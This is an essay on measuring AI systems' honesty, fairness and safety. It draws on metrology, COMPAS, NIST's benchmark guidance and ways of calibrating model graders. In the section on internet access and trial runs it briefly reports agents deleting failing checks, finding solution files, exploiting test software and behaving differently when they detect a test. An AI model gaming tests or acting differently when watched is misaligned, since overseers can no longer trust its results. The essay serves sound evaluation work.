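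The fourth step is to build the instrument, which consists of the people or software that will count the patterns, the guidelines they follow and the procedure for adding up the counts. Among possible annotators, sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the three groups may notice things that outsiders miss, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training.

Finally, the team chooses which cases to observe and applies the instrument to them. Adcock and Collier's framework traditionally leaves out this choice, since social scientists often start with a fixed body of material, such as a parliament's speeches. A chatbot has no fixed body of answers. It might produce 2 demeaning patterns per 1,000 ordinary conversations and 40 per 1,000 when users ask about one of the three groups, and a company could truthfully report either figure as "the rate".

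A complete measurand might therefore be "the mean number of occurrences of the five listed patterns, about the three listed groups, per answer, over all English-language conversations with version 4.1 at default settings in June 2026". The wording is clumsy, but it specifies both the quantity and the conditions, as "the length of the rod at 20 °C" does. In practice, teams go back and forth between the steps. For example, they may have to revise the definition when a pattern takes too much time or money to count.

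Test designers often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both include a general definition of a stereotype but no instructions for recognising one in a text. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, which may have conflicted on basic points, such as whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

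Similar gaps occur in tests of whether a model repeats its training data word for word. It may be unclear whether a match of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough or 50 are needed, and whether a translation counts. These choices affect the test result, which can decide copyright and privacy disputes.

A definition can also be explicit but too narrow. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard on AI testing describes an organisation that wants to assess the security of an AI system but defines security as that of the model alone. The results may be sound for the model but miss a badly protected server. NIST also notes that simplifying a concept can make results more repeatable, but that evaluators then learn less about the system. Two annotators who count slurs from a fixed list will agree almost every time, but both will miss an insult that uses none of the listed words.

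### Checking that the test measures the concept

A test should first give stable results, a property social scientists call reliability. One form is test–retest reliability, which means that measuring something again should give much the same answer if it hasn't changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a statistical model that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores. The model gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

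A measurement can give stable results and still measure the wrong thing. This is a failure of construct validity, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven kinds. The examples below come from their paper and from Wallach and colleagues.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the results look plausible? | A jump from 6 to 96 in a year doesn't |
| Content | Does the definition cover the concept and nothing else, and does the instrument follow it? | Income alone understates the social position of a wealthy artist who earns little |
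| Convergent | Do the results agree with those of an already validated test of the same concept? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
| Discriminant | Do the results differ from measurements of other concepts? | A count of demeaning text shouldn't just track hostile language |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts that didn't go into them? | A person's height should say something about their weight |
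| Hypothesis | Do the results support what people already know about the concept? | Demeaning text should be a common cause of users' complaints |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | Teachers whose jobs depend on test scores "teach to the test" |

Content validity includes three checks. The designer first checks whether people disagree about what the concept means and, if they do, must say which meaning the test uses. The designer then checks whether the definition includes the right observable things and whether it combines them correctly. A programming mistake that left one of the five patterns out of the total would fail the third check, even with a perfect definition.

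An example from American hospitals shows why several kinds of check are useful. Some hospitals use software to find the patients with the greatest need for programs that give extra care to people with complex health problems. Need is hard to observe, so many of these tools predict each patient's future costs instead. A check of face validity would probably accept this substitute because sick people generally cost more, but costs also depend on access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such tool and found that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs. Only 18% of the patients the tool selected were Black.

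A content check could have revealed the problem without any data, because anyone listing what determines costs would have included access to care. The discriminant check revealed it because the results varied with race in a way that need didn't explain. The predictive check also revealed it, because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. The program may have predicted costs very well, in which case testing its accuracy on new data, as is usual in machine learning, would have found nothing wrong.

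Convergent checks, which test whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, can make a flawed measure look valid. COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system, scores the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. COMPAS scores would probably agree well with those of other programs that rely on arrests, because they share this flaw. Two honesty tests for chatbots could also agree because of a shared flaw.

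Comparing conflicting results helps to find the cause only if the designers have kept the definition separate from the instrument. Suppose human annotators and a trained classifier both look for the five demeaning patterns and get very different totals. They share a definition, so at least one of the instruments must be at fault. If the classifier looked for stereotypes instead, nobody could tell whether the instruments or the definitions caused the difference. The same questions apply to AI models that grade other models' answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines these models using Jacobs and Wallach's scheme.

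None of this yields a certificate like the one that comes with a calibrated weight. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues concede that no one can say definitively how much is enough, though the standard should rise with the stakes. Evidence that a test is valid in one setting also doesn't automatically apply in another. A test of demeaning text that works for a customer-service chatbot needs checking again before anyone uses it on a novelist's writing assistant.

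### An honesty example: which wrong answers count?

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of two models is more honest about the limits of its knowledge. It asks each 100 factual questions. Model X gets 80 right and 12 wrong, and declines to answer 8. Model Y gets 50 right and 15 wrong, and declines 35. The laboratory could report the wrong answers in at least three ways.

| Measurand | Model X | Model Y |
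|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per question asked | 12/100 = 12% | 15/100 = 15% |
| Wrong answers per answer given | 12/92 = 13% | 15/65 = 23% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 12/20 = 60% | 15/50 = 30% |

X does better under the first two definitions and much worse under the last, even though the counts are the same throughout.

The last measurand resembles the "hallucination rate" already used by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. That rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

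This rate measures how readily a model guesses, but not how many wrong answers a user will get. That also depends on how much the model knows. A model with a hallucination rate of 60% that answers 90% of questions correctly gives 6 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model with a rate of 10% that answers 30% correctly gives 7.

Discriminant validity is a good argument for using the hallucination rate as a measure of honesty. Wrong answers per question depend heavily on knowledge. If X's developer taught it the answers to 15 of the 20 questions it now misses, and X still guessed on 60% of the rest, its wrong answers would fall from 12 to 3, making it look four times as honest when it had only become better informed.

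But the hallucination rate has a serious weakness too, because it falls when a model declines questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose the developer makes X decline 20 of the questions it now gets right. X then has 60 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 28 refusals, so its hallucination rate halves to 12/40, or 30%. That equals Y's rate, although X gives as many wrong answers as before and has become less useful. A model that declines everything scores a perfect 0%. The original rates for X and Y also cover different questions. X's covers the 20 it couldn't answer, while Y's covers 50, which may well be easier on average.

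The right measure depends on what the result is for. A clinic whose staff act on every answer should care most about wrong answers per answer given. A developer training a model to decline questions it can't answer correctly has more use for the hallucination rate. Publishing the counts of right, wrong and declined answers would be sensible, because readers could then calculate any of the three measures.

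Probably none of them measures honesty in the ordinary sense. Lying means saying something one believes is false, so an honest person can still be wrong. Counts of right and wrong answers can't separate a mistake from a lie, which is one reason to try to measure what happens inside a model. "Willingness to decline when it lacks the answer" is a more accurate name for the quantity.

### A fairness example: equal errors or equal meaning?

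Sometimes no system can satisfy competing definitions of fairness at the same time. The best-known case is again COMPAS. The journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly scored white defendants as low-risk more often than Black defendants. This made COMPAS unfair by a standard called error-rate balance. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that Black and white defendants with high-risk scores were equally likely to reoffend, which made COMPAS fair by a different standard, predictive parity.

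A short derivation shows why both sides could be right. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate). The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of those people whom the program flags. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. In a group of N people, the program correctly flags TPR × *p* × N. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × N people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate, FPR:

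FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a program has a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the program flags 400 of them. Since 80% of flags are correct, it must also flag 100 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false-positive rate of 20%. In the second group, it correctly flags 160 of the 200 who reoffend and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, a rate of 5%. Someone who doesn't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. Running the program more carefully won't change this unless the base rates, PPV or TPR change.

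The designers could instead give both groups a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The program would then flag 320 people in the second group, 160 of them wrongly, so a flag would be right half the time in that group and 80% of the time in the first. Alternatively, they could keep the PPV at 0.8 and set both false-positive rates to 5%. The formula then gives a true-positive rate of 20% in the first group and 80% in the second, so the program would miss 400 of the first group's 500 reoffenders.

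The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Otherwise, whoever picks the definition is choosing between values. Choosing error-rate balance gives more weight to people harmed by the program's mistakes, while choosing predictive parity gives more weight to having a score mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute disagreed about what fairness is, not about how well each had measured an agreed concept.

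The base rates need checking too. Suppose half the people in each group commit another crime, but the police arrest all the reoffenders in the first group and only 40% of those in the second. A program that relies on arrests will then record base rates of 50% and 20%, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. The formula still holds for arrests but no longer describes crime. It may be more useful to fix the definition of reoffending than to argue over which fairness measure to apply to such data.

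Comparing groups also leaves out much of what people mean by fairness. Some researchers prefer individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but then someone has to define "similar". Jacobs and Wallach cite the philosopher Richard Arneson's four accounts of equal opportunity and think comparisons of rates could capture one or two of them at most. A court could use scores with identical error rates for every group and still give defendants no way to challenge them.

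### Three ways to organise the work

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) set out one of the first procedures for getting from concepts to results, the values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO) model. The group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, wanted AI products to carry an ethics label similar to the energy label on a fridge. The label would cover six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

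*Implementing AI ethics* (Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, 2025) uses transparency to show how the levels fit together. A criterion specifies when the value is fulfilled or violated, such as whether the system's operation is documented. An indicator is a question about the criterion, such as "Are the characteristics of the AI system(s) documented?" The observables are the graded answers an assessor can choose from. According to HLRS, Stuttgart's supercomputing centre, each value ultimately receives a letter from A (best) to G.

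This method is easy to understand and takes fairly few resources to carry out. Its weak point is content validity. A question about documentation establishes only that documents exist, so a system could earn a good grade with 400 pages that no user can follow. The group warned that looking only at a company's processes invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large firms with well-staffed compliance departments, so it combined questions about processes with requirements for the system itself.

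Martin and colleagues think the model needs principles for how people ought to act, placed between the values and the criteria. They tried their extended version on a robot that investigates radiological hazards and on a face-swapping program, and argue that the indicators have to be adapted to each use.

NIST goes further in letting organisations design their own tests. In August 2026 it published a draft of AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation sets its own objectives, runs the system through Events and Tools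 that produce data on Blocks, and then asks what the results mean for its decision. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026) describes the Blocks as targeted measurement domains.

For example, a hospital might want an AI system to draft discharge letters that family doctors can rely on. Factual accuracy could be one Block, a trial week on two wards could be an Event, and a checklist for comparing each letter with the patient's records could be a Tool. The hospital would learn far more about its letters this way than from a general benchmark. But a second hospital with other objectives would choose other Blocks, and the two results would not be comparable in the metrological sense. A regulator that wanted comparable results would have to fix some of the Blocks and the ways of testing them for everyone.

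Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, sees the flexibility as a strength. The draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target, and Marks fears that companies will turn the framework into another checklist. The worry is reasonable, but a company that is free to choose its own Blocks can also leave out the ones on which its product does badly.

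*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes measurement trees, a method developed at NIST that mainly shows how a result was put together. The leaves of the tree are the data. Each point where branches meet represents a concept and has a score calculated by a stated rule from the scores below it. The root represents the overall concept. Readers can look at the root alone or trace a surprising score down to the data behind it.

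The table gives a rough correspondence between the three approaches and the steps described earlier.

| Step | Wallach and colleagues | VCIO | TEVV-Athlon | Measurement trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Background concept | Value | The organisation's objectives | Root |
| Definition | Systematized concept, including indicators | Criteria, with indicators phrased as questions | Blocks | Branches and the rules for combining them |
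| Instrument | Annotators, guidelines, scoring rules | Graded answers | Events and Tools | Supplied from outside |
| Result | Measurements | A letter for each value | Evidence for a decision | A score at every level |

### What a single score hides

VCIO's letters are ordinal, like the helpfulness ratings discussed in the first section. B is better than C, but the scale doesn't define by how much, so any average depends on the numbers chosen to stand for the letters. Suppose one system gets an A for privacy and an E for justice, while another gets a C for both. If A to G stand for 7 down to 1, both systems average 5. Using 10 for A, 8 for C and 2 for E would be just as legitimate, because it keeps the same order, but the averages would then be 6 and 8. Medians avoid this problem, but it is often better not to combine the letters. If categories have no order, as with types of harm, a tester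 can count the cases in each but not average them.

Even with proper numerical scores, the weights used to combine them can decide which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 9 for fairness and 5 for reliability, and another scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, the first wins by 7 to 6.5. If reliability gets 70% of the weight, the second wins by 7.1 to 6.2. A buyer who sees only the totals can't tell that the result depends on the designer's priorities. Equal weights also reflect a choice of priorities, though people seldom recognize them as one.

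Greenberg and colleagues' examples show that how data points are grouped into concepts can also affect the overall score. If the data points are 1, 3, 2 and 2, and scores are averaged at each level, grouping the first two under one concept and the last two under another gives both concepts and the whole a score of 2. Putting the 1 under its own concept and the other three under another gives concept scores of 1 and 2.33 and an overall score of 1.67. If each level uses the highest value instead of the average, the overall score is 3 with either grouping.

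The choice of rule for combining scores had a large effect in a NIST pilot study of an index called CoRIx. Testers rated risks to validity and reliability in three AI applications from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst. The meal planner scored 6.30 in scripted tests, 3.39 when people tried to make it misbehave and 2.80 when they used it normally. CoRIx took the highest score, so the overall risk was 6.30, whereas the average would have been 4.16. Taking the maximum is defensible for risk, because a good result in one setting shouldn't cancel out a bad one elsewhere. But it also means the least certain score can determine the result, and here the high scores in the scripted tests came from small samples. A reader can see this in the tree but not from the total alone. The tree doesn't yet show the uncertainty of each score, so Greenberg and colleagues advise against using the pilot to rank models.

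They also define a cautious way to compare two trees that have the same structure and rules. One tree ranks at or below another only if it does so at every point. If neither tree ranks at or below the other, the two have no order. Models X and Y from the honesty example would have no order if the tree included both wrong answers per question and the hallucination rate. This method can't always produce a full ranking, but it accurately reflects what the data support.

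### Who chooses the definition

Some critics distrust turning values into numbers because it can make a political choice look like a technical one. For example, the documentation for COMPAS called the risk assessment "an objective method", although its developers had chosen what counted as reoffending and which facts about a defendant to use. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such measurement always rests on assumptions and so is never objective. They also object to debating values in mathematical terms, because this makes it hardest for the people with the most at stake, such as defendants, to take part.

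Wallach and colleagues reply, in effect, that the definition should be more explicit. Every test of an abstract concept includes some meanings and excludes others, whether or not anyone writes them down. If the definition exists only in a program's code, only specialists can challenge it, whereas many more people can challenge a written list of patterns. A disabled reader could point out, for instance, that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

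The reply seems right but incomplete. Publishing a definition lets people object to it but gives them no power to change it. Northpointe could have printed its definition of reoffending on every score sheet, and defendants would still have had no say in it. Wallach and colleagues also note that people may feel excluded if a team consults them only after the definition is finished. And a definition has effects even when everyone can read it. Measuring demeaning text about three groups gives other groups a lower priority. If a company then blocks whatever the test flags, it may also block text that members of the three groups wanted help writing about their own lives.

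Most of the technical bodies leave the decision to others. The AI Ethics Impact Group lets regulators and users judge what is acceptable. In NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft, the organisation doing the assessment sets the objectives. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024), an overview of work at Britain's NPL, classes fairness as a "social" characteristic and explicitly goes no further into ethical issues. NIST suggests in its outline that testing may never fully address some heavily debated objectives, including some about ethical behaviour.

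This restraint is understandable, but if nobody else chooses a definition, whoever builds or buys the system will. A company that must show its product is fair, and may define fairness itself, can calculate the error rates and predictive values and then adopt whichever definition the product meets.

A regulator could prevent this by fixing the definition in advance, after hearing from the people it affects. If they disagree too deeply to settle on one definition, the regulator could require a report to include several measurands. For the program in the fairness example, the report would give false-positive rates of 20% and 5%, predictive values of 80% in both groups and true-positive rates of 80% in both. Six numbers are harder to use than one, but a court that kept using the program would have to explain why it accepts the gap between 20% and 5%, and a defendant's lawyer could argue about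 that without knowing the formula.

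## Building the test and its reference data

Suppose a regulator has chosen a measurand for version 4.1 of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The measurand is the share of the chatbot's answers to English-language questions, at default settings, that a panel of pharmacists would judge dangerous. A laboratory now has to build a test that a second laboratory should be able to run without asking the first for clarification, such as what the default settings are. The laboratories need a set of questions, a written procedure, a way of grading the answers and a reference to check the grading against.

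The main American guidance is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method, and software does the scoring in an automated evaluation. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, AI 800-2 is voluntary and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It doesn't seem to have published a final version as of early December, since none appears in its list of its AI centre's work, and July guidance that other institutes helped to write still linked to the draft.

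The July guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the EU. It builds on the NIST draft and addresses outside evaluators who use existing tests. Both documents focus on capabilities, or what a model can do. NAAIMES explicitly leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Yet most value requirements concern propensities, such as a chatbot's tendency to give dangerous advice or treat groups differently. Much of the guidance still applies to them, but a regulator will have to adapt it.

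### Choosing the questions

Ideally the laboratory would draw its questions at random from a log of real ones. If no log exists, the designers have to divide the subject into types and write questions for each.

The mix of question types can greatly change the result. Suppose 80% of users' questions concern doses and 20% concern combinations of drugs, and the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 2% of dose questions and 10% of combination questions. Users then get dangerous answers 3.6% of the time, but a test with equal numbers of each type would give a rate of 6%. Extra combination questions may help a laboratory study rare failures, as long as it weights the results back to 80:20 before reporting a rate for users.

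A large number of questions can also be misleading. If the designers put fifty drug names into each of ten sentence templates, they get 500 questions, but a chatbot that misreads one template may get fifty of them wrong for a single reason. NAAIMES recommends diverse items because quirks that many items share can distort the result.

### Settings that belong in the procedure

The table lists the main settings a second team would need to copy. Most come from NAAIMES, which tells evaluators to record them along with the version of the test code.

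| Setting | What to record | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, provider, safety filters | Providers may run the same model with less numerical precision or a shorter memory for text |
| Prompt | Exact wording, including standing instructions | The same request in other words can get a different answer |
| Tools and internet | Tools, permitted sites, limits on time and spending | The system may find the test's answers online |
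| Reasoning effort | The chosen level | More effort generally raises both scores and costs |
| Randomness | Temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is | Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests |
| Attempts | Number per question and how to combine them | One success in five attempts is easier than five in five |
| Scoring | Answer key or grading instructions, and the grader's version | A stricter grader finds more failures |

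In metrology, each of these settings would either be part of the measurand's definition or contribute to the uncertainty. A laboratory could fix one prompt, as the definition of the steel rod's length fixes the temperature, but its result would then apply only to that prompt. If the result is meant to hold for any reasonable wording, the laboratory has to try several wordings and report how much the scores vary.

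Using the same settings for every system doesn't always make a comparison fair. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep the grading identical, but to choose how far to standardise the way systems produce answers based on the purpose of the test. A regulator interested in the product people buy should use its default settings. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do should look for the prompt and settings that suit it best.

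This search can inflate the score. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and every prompt has a true success rate of 60%. Chance alone moves each score by about 5 points, so if the results are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 69%. NAAIMES therefore recommends choosing prompts with one set of questions and reporting results from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests experimenting on two to five items, using 70–80% of the items for tuning, and keeping 20–30% for the final test. With a 500-question benchmark, that leaves only 100 to 150 questions for the reported result. NAAIMES acknowledges that a large benchmark doesn't need to use so much of its data for tuning.

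Whether to allow internet access is an especially difficult choice. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers this choice particularly consequential because internet access can contaminate a test. A model may search for the benchmark's answers, and a coding agent may find a solution file or delete the checks that its program fails. Switching off the internet prevents some of this cheating, but if the chatbot normally looks up drug information online, it also changes the product under test. The laboratory could instead give the chatbot a saved copy of the relevant websites. This would keep conditions the same for every team, but the copy would gradually go out of date.

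NAAIMES advises evaluators to do small trial runs and read some of the transcripts before the full run. A summary score won't show that a model misunderstood the instructions or gave its answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Some models also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently, and listing the test's settings can't rule this out.

### What repeated attempts reveal

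Suppose two AI agents each complete 70% of their tasks on average. Agent A always succeeds at the same 70 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task. If the laboratory runs five attempts at each task, the score depends on how it combines the attempts.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 70% | 70% |
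| Tasks with at least one success in five | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks with a majority of successes | 70% | 84% |
| Tasks with five successes in five | 70% | 17% |

An operator could identify the tasks that A fails and give them to people. With B, nobody can tell in advance which attempt will fail. A single run through the 100 tasks would probably give the two agents similar scores and hide this difference.

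*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers at Princeton University, asks NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right, alongside capability. The NIST draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with tests that reword requests, rearrange data or simulate faults such as a tool that stops responding. They also want evaluators to ask agents how confident they are, compare the answers with the results, and report how severe failures are.

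Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each task five times and calculated twelve measures of reliability. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and the models are now at least a year old. The argument for repeating runs would hold for any system whose results vary, regardless of this trend.

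The main argument against requiring repeated runs and several wordings in every test is the amount of extra testing. Five runs of 500 questions in four wordings produce 10,000 answers instead of 500. A laboratory can manage this for short answers but perhaps not for agents that work for hours on each task. The requirement should depend on the measurand. A regulator who wants the average rate of dangerous answers often needs only one attempt at each of many questions, but a buyer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs repeated attempts to see whether it succeeds every time.

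The Princeton researchers also urged NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a precondition for serious safety testing. When they checked agents' complete records on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, they found that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores didn't show.

Other commenters wanted the guidance to cover more uses. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) calls for behavioural safety to be a separate field of evaluation and for guidance on tests that support certification, because insurers and regulators increasingly rely on the results. Civil rights groups, in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and hoped it would be expanded.

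### Calibrating a model that grades

Pharmacists can't read every answer in a large test, so laboratories often use a language model to grade the answers. The model is then a measuring instrument, so the laboratory should calibrate it against human judgements.

This takes two numbers. The grader's sensitivity is the share of dangerous answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If *p* is the true share of dangerous answers, the grader correctly flags sensitivity × *p* of all answers and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). The observed failure rate is the sum of the two. Solving for *p* gives:

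p = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Suppose the grader flags 12% of the chatbot's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. Of 1,000 answers, about 93 are dangerous. The grader flags about 75 of these and about 45 of the 907 acceptable ones, for a total of 120.

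The 12% corresponds to the 1,004 g that the shop scale displayed in the first section, and the 9.3% corresponds to the corrected weight. Rewriting the grader's instructions to make it less strict would be an adjustment, and the laboratory would have to recalibrate the grader afterwards. It would also have to recalibrate the grader whenever the supplier updates the grading model.

To find the model grader's sensitivity and specificity, pharmacists have to grade a sample that includes answers it passed. Checking only the 120 flagged answers would show that about 75 were dangerous, but it wouldn't reveal the 18 or so dangerous answers that the grader missed.

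The correction is very sensitive to errors in the specificity when failures are rare. If the laboratory estimated the 0.95 from 200 acceptable answers, its standard uncertainty is about 0.015. A specificity of 0.935 would give a corrected rate of 7.5%, and 0.965 would give 11.1%. With a specificity of 0.95 and an observed rate of 3%, the formula gives −2.7%, which is impossible. A negative result means that chance affected the observed rate or that the specificity is wrong for these answers, so it would be a mistake to replace it with zero and declare the chatbot safe.

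A poor grader makes the formula useless. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader flags dangerous and acceptable answers at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero. If they add up to 1.05, a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

Applying a grader's calibration to a different chatbot can cause errors that are harder to notice. Suppose another chatbot writes longer answers, and the grader wrongly flags 10% of its acceptable ones instead of 5%. If the grader flags 12% of its answers overall, the true rate is 2.9%. A laboratory using the old specificity would instead report 9.3% and rank the two chatbots as equal. This is the commutability problem that chemists have with processed serum. Laboratories can address it by checking the grader on answers from each system being tested.

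Laboratories that do so can use another correction, prediction-powered inference. NAAIMES mentions it as a way to make such grading more reliable. Suppose the grader flags 12% of 5,000 answers, and pharmacists grade a random 500 of them. In this sample, the grader flags 65 answers (13%) and the pharmacists flag 50 (10%). The laboratory subtracts the 3-point difference from the 12% and reports 9%. The laboratory doesn't have to assume the grader performs as well as it did on an earlier set of answers.

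Both methods treat the pharmacists' judgement as correct. If the pharmacists consistently overlook a certain drug interaction, calibration will make the grader's results agree with their mistake. NAAIMES suggests that evaluators consider using several graders and checking how often they agree, but graders built on similar models may make the same mistakes.

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

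*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) is one of the largest reviews of language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mainly for construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, taking whatever items were easy to get.

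Such items often come from existing examinations. Problems from a mathematics examination without calculators, for instance, usually contain easy numbers, so a model could score well on them and still fail with the awkward numbers in a company's accounts. The review relied on published papers, so some designers may have made checks they didn't describe, but a second team couldn't repeat those checks.

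Answer keys contain mistakes too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports a manual recheck of 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test covering 57 subjects. It estimates that 6.49% of the test's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or an unclear question. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had errors.

Mistakes in the answer key distort some measurements more than others. Suppose an agent says it is 95% confident about each of 100 tasks and gets 95 right. If the key is wrong for 10% of the tasks, the agent will score only about 86 and look overconfident, although its confidence matched its true success rate. The Princeton researchers found this effect in τ-bench, where almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success once they removed tasks with known grading errors.

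Tests of agents can fail in more ways because they need a working environment as well as questions. Zhu and colleagues' *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that τ-bench counted some empty responses as successes. Steunebrink's *How to Create a Benchmark* (2026) lists flaws that audits have found in widely used agent benchmarks, including incomplete checking programs, test software that agents can exploit, contaminated data and missing statistical tests.

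Steunebrink recommends checking a benchmark with control submissions. A simple control is an agent that does nothing, which should score zero on any task that requires action. Chemists similarly run a "blank", a sample with none of the substance they are looking for. If the blank gives a reading, something is wrong with the method. Designers can also submit a solution that experts know to be correct and check that it passes.

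### What would make a dataset a reference

A benchmark needs more than publication to become a reference in the metrological sense. To make a certified reference material for cholesterol, for example, a producer prepares a large batch of serum and divides it into vials. The producer measures vials from different parts of the batch to check that they are alike, and stores others for months to see whether the concentration drifts. Each step adds to the uncertainty on the certificate. If the assigned value is 5.00 mmol/L and the standard uncertainties are 0.03 for the measurement, 0.02 for differences between vials and 0.02 for storage, the combined uncertainty is √(0.03² + 0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.04 mmol/L.

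A collection of chatbot answers that experts have graded could serve a similar purpose, because laboratories could use it to calibrate their graders. The table shows what each requirement might mean for such a dataset.

| Requirement | Cholesterol serum | Graded answers about medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Documented origin | Donors, processing and batch | Who wrote the questions, which systems answered them, and when |
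| Assigned value | Concentration with its uncertainty | A label for each answer, with the degree of expert agreement |
| Homogeneity | Any vial gives the same result within stated limits | Any portion sent to a laboratory gives the same result within stated limits |
| Stability | The concentration doesn't drift | The labels stay correct and the answers stay out of training data |
| Expiry | A date on the certificate | A date, or earlier after a leak or a change in medical advice |
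| Custodian | The producer | A body that corrects errors, numbers the versions and withdraws old ones |

Uncertainty in a label can come from expert disagreement as well as carelessness. Suppose ten pharmacists independently grade 1,000 answers. They all find 850 acceptable and 50 dangerous, but split evenly over the other 100. The share of dangerous answers is between 5% and 15%, depending on how the panel settles the disputed cases. Dropping these cases from the dataset because they have no clear label would make a grader look better in calibration than it is in use, where it will have to grade disputed answers too.

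Homogeneity matters when a custodian limits leaks by sending different questions or answers to different laboratories. If one portion is harder than another, the laboratories' results will differ even if every laboratory works perfectly. The custodian can check for differences in difficulty in advance by running several models or graders on every portion.

Unlike serum, a computer file doesn't decay, and a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, will show whether anyone has changed it. But the answers it contains can become outdated. If a medicines agency lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller, an answer that pharmacists rightly passed in March may be dangerous in June.

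China's plan for a top tier of datasets with "the highest metrological characteristics" uses the language of physical standards. The 1993 edition of the metrologists' glossary defined a primary standard as one with the highest metrological qualities, whose value people accept without reference to other standards of the same quantity. A dataset in the top tier could be one labelled by the best available method. For cancer images, a biopsy result would rank above a radiologist's opinion because it is more direct evidence about the tumour.

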